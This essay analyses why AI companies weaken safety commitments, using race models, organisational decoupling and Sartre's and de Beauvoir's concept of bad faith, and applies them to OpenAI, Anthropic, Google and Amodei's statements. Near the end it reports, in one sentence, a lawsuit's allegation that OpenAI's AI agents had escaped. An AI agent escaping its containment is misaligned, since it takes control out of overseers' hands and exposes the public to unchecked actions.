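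Whether AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends largely on how much a company gains by getting ahead. Askell and her co-authors assume at least a moderate advantage for the first company to develop a system, but they acknowledge that there may be none, since later companies can learn from the leader's research. They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they don't believe this and warn that treating companies this way can make it come true. OpenAI's quick recovery after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that being late sometimes does a company little harm.

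The competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google are a kind of conditional promise, but neither company builds trust by giving its rivals a reliable way to show that they have kept their safeguards. A company that can't see what its rival is doing may assume that the rival has dropped them.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) suggests that people respond to what their rivals do. More than 300 participants, matched in pairs, chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised a participant's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

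The researchers had predicted that participants would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. In later, exploratory analyses, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The evidence that falling behind made people less careful is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The participants were individuals risking their own winnings, whereas an AI company's risks fall partly on other people.

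### Races with more than two companies

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The probability that its AI works equals its safety level, and otherwise the AI causes a disaster. The teams' "enmity", also between 0 and 1, measures how much they mind losing. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

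If no team knows how skilled anyone is, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity (how much they mind losing to another team) and *μ* is the range of skill. When *μ* is 1, a team can gain as much by abandoning all precautions as by going from the lowest skill to the highest. Two teams with full enmity then both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, the risk rises to 80%. If two teams have only half as much enmity, they take every precaution and the risk falls to zero.

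Information can make the race more dangerous. When the two teams with full enmity know their own skill, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, and it is also 67% when each knows the other's skill. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a leader does the same to stay ahead if it knows its rival is close.

Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy undermines restraint. Armstrong and his co-authors seem to contradict this, but they model a single race with one winner and no later rounds, so nobody can use information about a rival to reward or punish it. The kind of information also matters. An embedded evaluator could help rivals trust each other by confirming that a company had kept its safeguards, without revealing how capable its next model was and therefore how close the race is.

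In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies to compare one company's restraint with a rule that binds all of them. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen to serve their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than under the common limit.

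Gan also uses the model to assess the White House Accord. The accord's audits might make companies spend more on safety, but the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop. Even if every company devoted 25% of its computing power to safety, five times the model's starting level, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts, so the comparison between one company and a common rule is more useful than any of the percentages. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also reports results for a lower starting risk.

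### Promises made before their cost is known

In the games, a promise is a choice that a company makes again in each round. In reality, a company often gets much of the benefit when it makes the promise and makes most of the sacrifices years later. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is worth announcing now but will not be worth carrying out when the time comes.

Suppose a pledge to pause brings a company 3 units of benefit in trust, recruits and customers. Pausing would lose it 5 units, and it thinks there is a 40% chance that it will have to pause. The expected loss is 2 units, so the pledge is worth making. But by the time the pause falls due, the company has already hired the recruits and signed the customers. If it would now lose 5 units by pausing and only 2 by breaking its word, it will break the pledge, even if it was sincere at the start and nothing unexpected has happened.

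Anthropic's pause pledge fits this pattern only in part. The company's incentives had changed, but it had also learned that the next safeguards were harder to build than it had thought. Williams and Freund note that the pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. A company that judges its own models can avoid a burdensome promise without breaking or rewriting it, by finding that its condition has not been met.

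A possible remedy for time inconsistency is to set the consequences of breaking a promise early, while the promise is still easy to make. A company could sign a contract, give an outside body a veto, or put money in a fund that it would lose if it broke the promise. OpenAI's agreement with California partly does this, since the company can't end it without the state's written consent.

### Money, staff and politics

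A company's need for capital can make it care less about later rounds of the game. If a company gives the next round a weight of 0.9 but thinks it has only an 80% chance of raising enough money to take part, the effective weight is 0.72. At that weight, the company has enough reason to keep a promise if every breach is discovered, but not if only a quarter are. Investors can also ask for changes directly, as OpenAI's did when they wanted ordinary shares instead of capped returns.

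Vague wording makes a breach harder to detect, because people who know exactly what a company did may still disagree about whether it broke its promise. For the same reason, a vague promise may stay in place for years. A precise one forces the company to comply, break it openly or change the text. The games don't include the option of changing the text, and a rival or customer who punishes only breaches will not punish a company that rewrites its promises. Companies amend their commitments often enough for this to matter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

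Safety staff affect both what a company does and what outsiders learn about it. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its strongest advocate when Sutskever left the company, but a departure can also reveal a problem, as Leike's did. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reported in October that three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". This is one side of a dispute, but if other employees believe it, they may be less willing to report a broken promise.

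Political change can remove the threat of legislation that gives companies a reason to keep their promises. The Los Angeles Times reports that Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, and that his administration cancelled requirements for developers to share safety test results with the government. The companies' 2023 promises stayed the same, but they had less reason to expect legislation if they broke them.

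### Decoupling

The games also represent a company as a single person who decides and then acts. In a large organisation, one group may write a policy while another does the work. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal rules because outsiders expect them, and then keep those rules from affecting their daily work. Organisational theorists call the resulting gap decoupling. It can happen without anyone lying, since the people who write a policy may believe in it but have no power over the budget.

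OpenAI's promise of computing power looks like a case of this, because the safety team had to get its chips through an ordinary quarterly budget. The promise could be broken without anyone deciding to break it, because each manager had a more urgent use for the chips.

Companies can more easily depart from their stated safety policies when nobody has the job of comparing policy with practice. When Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. They suggest that the frameworks currently work better as internal tools for improving risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold companies accountable.

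An audit can reduce decoupling if the auditor looks at budgets, records and models as well as documents. But, as with Responsible Care, a company can also follow a policy faithfully without achieving its intended result.

### Other explanations

Competition explains some of the failures well. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals did, and Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for removing the pause pledge. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that only some of the four companies that weakened their pause pledges attached conditions about competitors. Competition also doesn't explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon when a rival was ready to take its place. A game-theoretic model could account for the refusal by assuming that Anthropic valued its reputation more than the contracts, but such a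 model can explain any outcome if we choose the payoffs afterwards. It is more useful if we estimate the payoffs first and then check whether the company behaves as predicted.

Alternatively, the companies may never have meant to keep their promises. This explanation fits a pledge that a company ignores from the start, and one source said that OpenAI's safety team had been short of chips from the beginning. It fits Anthropic's pause pledge less well, because the company did a lot of work to meet the policy's earlier requirements. An insincere company would have had little reason to do work that outsiders couldn't see.

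Companies often say they changed their commitments because they learned from experience. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, it wrote that it had "learned a great deal about its benefits and its shortcomings". If learning were the main cause, we would expect companies to tighten some rules as well as loosen others, and to explain both kinds of change equally well. Google DeepMind's latest revision fits this pattern fairly well, but Zhu's industry-wide figures do not, because most changes to existing commitments loosened them, and companies were less likely to announce a weakening clearly than a strengthening.

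Companies probably weakened some of their commitments out of honest learning, since a company that promises too much will mostly learn that it should have promised less. But learning probably doesn't explain why companies have been silent about the changes, because a company that finds a mistake in its rules usually has a good reason to say so.

The pauses of 2026 are a useful test because the companies mostly held back without a written duty to do so. They had just had serious incidents, which gave them more to lose from carelessness. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down at about the same time, so being careful put them at less of a disadvantage. Both changes should favour restraint in the games, but they may fade as the memory of the incidents does. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what the companies would do in a quieter year.

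### Why famous failures mislead

The best-known cases make promises seem to fail more often than they do, because journalists are more likely to cover a company that deletes a promise than one that quietly keeps it for a third year. Suppose companies make 100 promises and break 20 of them. If the press covers 15 of the broken promises and 8 of the 80 kept ones, a reader will conclude that companies break about 65% of their promises (15 of 23) rather than 20%.

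The table has the same bias, since most of its rows are there because something dramatic happened. The cases are also not independent, since five of the eleven promises are OpenAI's alone and two are Anthropic's. Broader studies are more encouraging. On average, the signatories of the 2023 White House commitments could show that they had met about half of the indicators.

Counting kept promises may overstate their effect, because some may have changed nothing. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who reviewed the companies' replies for MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), said it was unclear whether the companies would have taken the same measures anyway. To measure how long commitments last, researchers would need to list every promise when a company makes it, record what the company was already doing, and track every promise,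 including the dull ones.

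## Bad faith and authentic responsibility

AI companies that weaken a safety promise often say that competition left them little choice. In *L'Être et le Néant* (1943; in English, *Being and Nothingness*), Jean-Paul Sartre described how people use such explanations to hide their own choices from themselves, which he called bad faith. We cannot use this concept to determine what executives privately believe, but it is useful for judging the reasons they give in public. The pressure they describe is usually real, but they often talk as if it had left the company no decision to make.

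### How bad faith differs from lying

A liar knows the truth and wants someone else to believe something different. If a manager knows that a product failed its safety test but tells customers it passed, the lie works because the customers can't see the result. In bad faith, the deceiver and the deceived are the same person. That sounds impossible, because people would have to know the truth to hide it from themselves.

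Sigmund Freud's theory explains self-deception by dividing the mind. A censor keeps unwelcome wishes out of consciousness, so one part of a person can deceive another. Sartre replies that the censor has to recognize a wish before it can block it. The censor therefore knows the truth and hides it, which is what Freud's theory was meant to explain.

Sartre's own answer relies on our ability to be aware of something without thinking about it. Someone counting cigarettes thinks about the cigarettes, but if asked what they are doing, they can answer at once that they are counting. Similarly, people can sense an unwelcome truth and keep their attention away from it. They also accept weak evidence. Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff (2026) explain in *A Perpetually Disintegrating Synthesis* that a person in bad faith decides in advance not to let the evidence settle the matter.

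Suppose a team wants to release an AI model on Friday. It runs a test that takes an hour, skips one that takes a month, and reports that it found no sign of danger. The report is true, but if the team skipped the longer test because it suspected that test would find danger, it has deceived both itself and its readers.

### Facticity and transcendence

Sartre explains bad faith using two aspects of human life, facticity and transcendence. Facticity is everything about our situation that we can't change at will, such as our past, our body and our position in society. Transcendence is our freedom to respond to those facts and to aim at something different. A woman who has lost her job can't undo that, but she can decide what to do next. Sartre thinks we can and should recognize both aspects. In bad faith we confuse them so we can stress whichever one excuses us.

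Sartre's best-known example of bad faith is a café waiter whose movements are a little too quick and precise, as if he were a machine. The man is playing at being a waiter. His duties are real and include getting up at 5 a.m., but he could stay in bed, "even though it meant getting fired". If he thinks of himself as nothing but a waiter, he no longer notices that he chooses to get up. Sartre adds that customers encourage this attitude, because they want a grocer to be only a grocer.

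*Bad Faith and Sartre's Waiter* (2009) points out that the waiter becomes a less obvious example of bad faith the more closely we examine him. He may simply enjoy performing, or be good at his job. The example works better as a general warning about roles. An executive who says that the head of a company has to keep up with its rivals is likewise treating a role as if it left no choice.

In another example, a woman is on a first date with a man whose intentions she understands. When he tells her he finds her attractive, she takes it only as a sign of respect. Then he takes her hand. Leaving it there would encourage him, but withdrawing it would spoil the evening. She leaves it there without noticing and talks about life in general, as if her hand were an object unconnected to her.

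Sartre is very sure of what this woman thinks, and he doesn't consider that she might have good reasons to avoid a confrontation. But his example shows that people can make a choice by letting something continue. A company does this if it keeps selling a model while putting off deciding whether the model has crossed a danger threshold.

### Denying freedom and denying constraint

People can deceive themselves by denying that they are free or by denying the facts that limit them. Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff illustrate the denial of freedom with a man who ends a relationship by WhatsApp and explains that he is just a coward. He is right that the act was cowardly, but he talks as if his cowardice had left him no choice.

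Their example of the denial of constraint is Mathieu, the main character in one of Sartre's novels. He wants to stay free of commitments even after the woman he has been seeing for years becomes pregnant. His brother tells him that real freedom means "frankly confronting situations into which one had deliberately entered".

A company denies its freedom when it says "we had no choice" about something it could have refused to do. It denies constraint when it assumes that good intentions are enough, for example by promising safeguards without finding out whether anyone can build them. Anthropic's pause pledge may have involved both kinds of denial. In 2023 the company promised safeguards that it did not yet know how to build, and in 2026 it wrote that it "cannot" commit to the strictest ones on its own. However, under the 2023 policy, the company planned to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

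Some people deny both at once. Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff imagine a hiring manager named Brown who sincerely sees herself as a champion of diversity. Yet she always hires the white candidate, even when minority candidates are equally good or better, and each time she has a list of reasons. She treats her ambition as a fact about herself and explains away the facts about what she does.

An AI company could behave like Brown if it thought of itself as careful and found a new reason each time it loosened a rule. Each reason might be convincing, so an outsider would have to look at the whole series of decisions to notice this. The pattern is worth looking for because Zhu found that most changes to existing commitments weakened them in some way. But his figures cover a dozen companies and can't show that any of them deceived itself.

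How much a fact limits us also depends on what we want. Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff quote Sartre's example of a rock that is an obstacle to someone who wants to move it but a help to someone who wants to climb it for the view. Likewise, a rival's faster progress is a serious problem for an AI company that wants to stay at the frontier, but a much smaller one for a company that only wants to study how to make models safe. A company that says competition forces it to hurry should therefore also say that it has chosen to compete at the frontier.

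Sartre describes another evasion that companies can easily use. A man reproached for something he did may reply that he is free and has become a different person. He can change, but he still did what he did. OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 are open to a similar complaint. Altman presented them without mentioning the 2018 Charter, as if OpenAI could adopt new principles without explaining what had become of its promise to help a careful rival.

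### The serious person

In *The Ethics of Ambiguity*, Simone de Beauvoir (1947) describes the "serious man", who treats a goal he has chosen as an absolute duty. He might serve a revolution, an army or a business. Once he has accepted the goal, he no longer asks whether it justifies the sacrifices it requires, because he has forgotten that he chose it.

One of her examples is a colonial administrator who builds a highway even though the work kills many local people. He considers the highway useful but does not ask what it is useful for. Because he thinks the road has absolute value, "he persuades himself that what he sacrifices is nothing". She adds that such a person worries constantly, because anything might threaten the thing he serves.

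In AI, "winning the race", "the mission" or even "safety" could become such a goal. A company that believes the world will be safer if it stays in the lead can justify almost any release as a contribution to safety, and it sees every rival's progress as an emergency. The belief may be correct, but the company becomes serious in de Beauvoir's sense when no result could make it reconsider.

Someone who pauses a training run only because the policy requires it has avoided the decision as much as someone who continues only because a rival did. Existentialists therefore can't say that a company should always keep its promises. Sartre describes a gambler who has resolved to stop but has to make the resolution again each time he faces the table, because yesterday's decision can't stop him from playing. A safety policy has the same weakness, since the people who wrote it can't make the next decision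 for those who have to apply it.

De Beauvoir pays more attention than Sartre does to how much freedom people really have. She does not accuse people of dishonesty if slavery or ignorance has left them no way to question the world around them, but she does blame those who could question it and choose not to. An engineer who would lose a work visa by resigning therefore has a better excuse than a chief executive, as does a small developer with one customer compared with a trillion-dollar company.

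### What authentic responsibility requires

Sartre calls the alternative to bad faith authenticity, which means recognizing both the facts and one's freedom to respond to them. In his wartime diaries, he distinguishes accepting a situation, which is merely resigning oneself to it, from assuming it. People who assume a situation treat it as their own, almost as if they had ordered it themselves, and start from it to change something.

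A company takes authentic responsibility for a decision when it acknowledges the real constraints, acknowledges that it is still making a choice, and answers for the result. A company that says "our rivals may overtake us if we delay this model, and we have decided to delay it anyway" meets the first two conditions. A company that acknowledges the same risk and says "we have decided not to delay it" also meets them, so authenticity does not determine which decision is right.

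Sincerity is not enough either, according to Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff. They argue that Sartre considers good faith, usually understood as honestly being what one claims to be, a form of bad faith. For example, a man who declares that he is not a coward treats courage as a possession, when he will have to be brave again the next time he is in danger. Several other scholars disagree and read good faith as an honest attempt to face one's freedom or to follow the evidence.

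Whichever reading is right, the point about courage applies to AI companies. Even if a developer is sincere in calling itself safety-focused and its record supports the description, it still has to take care with the next model, and its reputation isn't evidence that it has.

Taking responsibility for a choice is also not enough to make it acceptable. De Beauvoir's adventurer knows that he is free and makes no excuses, but he treats other people as instruments. She thinks he comes close to being moral but fails because he ignores their freedom. A company could avoid self-deception by saying openly that it had chosen to race and that the public would bear much of the risk, but the public would still have had no say.

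### Can a company be in bad faith?

These ideas are about people and do not obviously apply to an organisation. The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation can be a moral agent because it has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules that determine which decisions count as the company's own. When a board approves a product under those rules, we can say that the company decided to sell it, for reasons recorded in its plans and policies.

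Christian List and Philip Pettit took this further in *Group Agency* (2011). They argued that a group can reach conclusions that don't simply match what most of its members think. To see how, suppose an AI company must pause if a model has reached a danger threshold and the safeguards are inadequate. Three directors vote:

| | Has the model reached the threshold? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should the company pause? |
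|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the board accepts both conditions for a pause and rejects the pause. To avoid this, it could vote only on the two conditions and follow the rule. It would then pause, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that a group with procedures like this can form judgements of its own. They think such a group can be responsible for what it does if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

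This is a good argument for holding companies responsible, but it does not show that they can deceive themselves. On Sartre's account, bad faith requires "the unity of a single consciousness", in which the same person both knows something and avoids knowing it. A company has no consciousness as far as we know, and it has the internal divisions that Sartre denied in the individual mind. If the laboratory staff know that a test failed and the press officers do not, the press officers can say something false without anyone deceiving themselves. A manager may have lied to them, or nobody may have told them. The board in the table also contradicts itself, but none of its members is hiding anything.

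On a more modest view, executives can be in bad faith in the ordinary sense, because they are people. An organisation also accepts certain reasons when it adopts a policy or publishes an explanation, and we can ask whether those reasons deny a choice or ignore a constraint without supposing that the company has a mind. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Design* (Abhari, Rivera and Xiao, 2025) applies existentialist ideas to individuals, and calls for AI designers to take "authentic responsibility" by continually reflecting on their choices rather than relying on fixed principles.

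A drawback of the modest view is that a company's public explanation may not be what anyone there believes. A press officer may have written it, and the executives may have had different reasons. An explanation can therefore have the form of bad faith even if nobody has deceived themselves. This matters less than it may seem, because employees, customers and officials have to rely on the published reasons whether or not anyone at the company believes them.

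### Four questions for a company's explanation

We can turn these ideas into four questions to ask when a company weakens a commitment or declines to make one:

- Does the company name the choice as its own?
- Does it state the constraint accurately?
- Does it admit what it is giving up?
- Does it accept outside judgement?

This test applies Sartre's and de Beauvoir's ideas to AI companies, which is a new use of them, and neither philosopher proposed it. The first two questions come from the two ways of deceiving oneself. The question about what a company gives up comes from de Beauvoir's administrator, who counts his victims as nothing. This question matters especially for safety promises, because the public loses protection when a company weakens one.

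Outside judgement is necessary because people who deceive themselves are poorly placed to notice it. The need for it also follows from the idea that responsibility includes a duty to give reasons. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) argues that those who act owe a justification to everyone their action affects, and that those people may question the reasons. On that view, a company that has explained a decision in a blog post still has to answer questions from the people the decision affects.

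The test assesses how a company explains a decision, so a terrible decision explained well could do better than a good one explained badly. A communications team could also learn to satisfy the first three questions by writing in a frank tone. Outside judgement is harder to fake because the company has to give someone else access or power.

The table applies the test to four explanations. The ratings are judgements, and a reasonable person could change several of them by one step.

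| | Names the choice | States the constraint accurately | Admits what it gives up | Accepts outside judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's competitor clause** | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| **Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause pledge** | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| **Google's reasons for dropping its weapons pledge** | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| **Amodei's case against stopping** | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

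### The competitor clause

OpenAI's clause permits the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but does not require it to. If OpenAI ever uses the clause, it will be choosing to, and it can't truthfully say that its policy forced it. The clause also requires OpenAI to confirm what the rival has done, which is better than a vague reference to a race.

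OpenAI's commitment deals less well with what the public would lose. The company must announce that it has lowered its safeguards, but it can still say that this adds little to the overall risk. If five companies each lower their safeguards and say the same, the public faces the combined risk even though none has admitted to a significant loss of safety.

OpenAI makes all these judgements itself. The safety committee of its nonprofit parent could object, but the clause doesn't require any outsider to agree. This doesn't mean OpenAI is acting in bad faith now, since it is not known to have used the clause. If it does, the explanation it gives will be a better test of its good faith than the clause itself.

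### The pause pledge

When Anthropic removed its pause pledge, it gave detailed and fairly convincing reasons to think that it could not build the promised safeguards in time. But those reasons do not show that it could not pause, which is what it had pledged to do if the safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic argues that a careful company would make the world less safe by pausing alone, which is a prediction about what others would do. A company that relies on such a prediction is making a bet on the public's behalf. It would be more accurate for Anthropic to say it had decided not to pause alone than to say it "cannot" commit to the strictest safeguards alone.

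The word "cannot" does not by itself prove bad faith. In the same month, Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms, and everyone understood that the company could have accepted them and chose not to.

Holden Karnofsky's personal post comes closer to authentic responsibility than Anthropic's announcement, because he openly acknowledged the move away from pausing and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression it had given. Anthropic's independent trust must now approve certain risk reports, which adds some outside judgement. But Anthropic still decides whether a model is capable enough for the remaining promises to apply.

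### Google's weapons pledge

Google's explanation is the weakest of the four. The company was right that countries are competing over AI, and it is entitled to think that democracies should lead. But neither point shows that it had to drop its limits on weapons and surveillance.

The argument resembles de Beauvoir's highway example. Democratic leadership in AI may be a worthy goal, but one still has to ask what it is for, and whether a particular weapon or surveillance system serves that purpose. Google could have said that it now wanted to do some of the work it had ruled out in 2018, described that work, and explained why the risk to the people it would affect was acceptable. Many employees would still have objected, but they would have known what Google had decided. Google also decides for itself whether a project meets its new standards.

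### Amodei's case against stopping

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei argued that developers' and governments' choices can make AI much more or much less dangerous, and he rejected the idea that building it carries a fixed chance of disaster. Later in the essay, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". A suspicious reader might think he emphasizes freedom when he explains why Anthropic should build AI, and constraint when someone asks it to stop.

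The two claims can both be true, because one company may have a lot of control over how it trains its own models and very little over whether the rest of the world trains any. But the word "infeasible" leaves unclear who is unable to stop. A worldwide halt may well be infeasible, but Anthropic can stop its own work. Amodei accepts this when he says the company would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

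Amodei's reasons also better support the claim that stopping AI development is undesirable than the claim that it is infeasible. He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. The benefits are a reason to want AI, but they aren't evidence that nobody can prevent it. The argument about authoritarian states does assume that they would continue if democracies stopped, which is a claim about feasibility, but he would have to defend that claim separately.

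Amodei does take responsibility for a choice when he calls stopping undesirable, because a company with no alternative would not need to argue against one. He also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, which many executives would leave out, and says that Anthropic has made many mistakes.

He is less open to correction on the overall strategy. He believes Anthropic's record validates it, and Anthropic would stop only if "we" came to believe safe AI was impossible. Embedded evaluators and the law he proposes would bring in other people's judgement. But the company's own belief remains the deciding factor unless evaluators can publish an unfavourable conclusion or a regulator can act on one.

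Anthropic's critics can also be in bad faith. Someone who demands that the company stop tomorrow, and refuses to consider what other developers would then do, is denying a constraint. They might still be right that the company should stop, but they would need to explain why stopping would be worthwhile even if nobody followed.

### Lying, hypocrisy, weakness of will and honest revision

Bad faith is only one possible explanation for a broken or weakened promise. Suppose a company skips a test that it had promised to run, releases the model, and says, "A rival was about to launch, so we had no choice." Several quite different stories could lie behind that sentence:

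- The executives knew that no rival was about to launch. They lied.
- They criticize rivals for skipping the test but never meant to run it themselves. They are hypocrites.
- They believed that they ought to run the test, and gave in to the pressure. This is weakness of will, and in private they might admit that they were wrong.
- They had already concluded that the test was useless, and can produce a memo from before the rival's plans were known. This is honest revision, though they explained it badly.
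- The rival was real, and they never asked what would happen if they launched a month later, because they preferred not to know. This is bad faith.

A company's public statement can sound the same to outsiders whether its executives were careless, acted in bad faith or lied. To tell these cases apart, we would need evidence of what the executives knew and when, such as internal messages, drafts or testimony. The distinction can be fine. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If staff missed the signs, they may have been careless. If they saw the signs but avoided concluding that the agents had escaped, that would be closer to bad faith. If they reached that conclusion and still told the public that everything was under control, they lied.

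Some of the failures have better explanations than bad faith. An organisational equivalent of weakness of will better describes why OpenAI's safety researchers were short of computing power, since managers could put other needs first without believing anything false. xAI exempted a coding model from its limit on lying, but the public record does not show whether it had drafted the rule badly or wanted the credit for a strict rule without the inconvenience.

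A revision to a commitment deserves the benefit of the doubt when the company announces it before needing it, gives reasons specific to it, and is also willing to tighten rules. Anthropic's switch to less frequent testing in 2024 meets most of these criteria, but the footnote about competitors that it added without announcement in the same revision does not.

We should be slow to accuse anyone of bad faith, because the charge is hard to disprove. If executives deny deceiving themselves, a critic can reply that self-deceived people would deny it too. It is fairer to criticize the company's explanation, for instance by pointing out that the company wrote "cannot" where it meant "will not". The company can answer that criticism by showing that it had no alternative.

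Competition would create pressure to drop a promise even if every executive were honest with themselves. Bad faith can help explain why sincere people give in to that pressure without feeling that they have decided anything. It may also explain why warnings about a race do so little to slow it, since each company can describe the race accurately and still think of it as something the others are doing.

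### Responsibility for the race

If competition pushes every company towards weaker safeguards, it may seem unfair to blame any one of them. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young dealt with a similar problem in her work on sweatshops, which Buddeberg applies to AI. Factory owners, clothing brands and shoppers all contribute to bad working conditions, but each can offer the excuse that they didn't know, were following orders, or were powerless because of competition.

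Young's answer was to add a second kind of responsibility to ordinary blame for causing a particular harm. She described a forward-looking responsibility, shared by everyone who takes part in the unjust system or benefits from it, to work together to change it. How much each must do depends on their position and power. She included the exploited workers, who have little power but know the system well and have the strongest reason to change it.

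In AI, this would extend responsibility to investors who reward speed, customers who never ask about safety, and governments that punish a supplier for sticking to its limits. Amodei's remark that the risks also depend on the societies that govern AI fits this view. But companies could easily turn shared responsibility into another excuse, by saying that society must decide and carrying on in the meantime. Young's emphasis on power counts against that excuse, because the largest developers can delay a model, publish evidence or help to write a law, while most of the people who would suffer from a disaster cannot.

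A company that blames the race therefore takes on an extra duty to help end it. It can't truthfully say that it could slow down only under a common rule while opposing every rule strict enough to let it do so. Buddeberg suspects that technology companies call for regulation at least partly for profit. Even if they do, a company that supported a strict law for selfish reasons would still be helping to change the system.

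She also notes that governments use the same excuse as companies. Lawmakers who weaken rules on working conditions in supply chains argue that their economy must stay competitive. A country that refuses to regulate AI because another country might get ahead is reasoning as its companies do, and we can ask it the same four questions.

Buddeberg adds that people can share responsibility only if they can find out what is going on and discuss it. She draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who thought that everyone has a duty to help bring common problems to light. Doing so is harder when a few companies hold most of the information and own some of the platforms on which the public debates it. She also criticizes the industry for concealing the poorly paid workers who label data for AI systems. The safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks, so a company could fully comply with its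 framework without being accountable to those workers.
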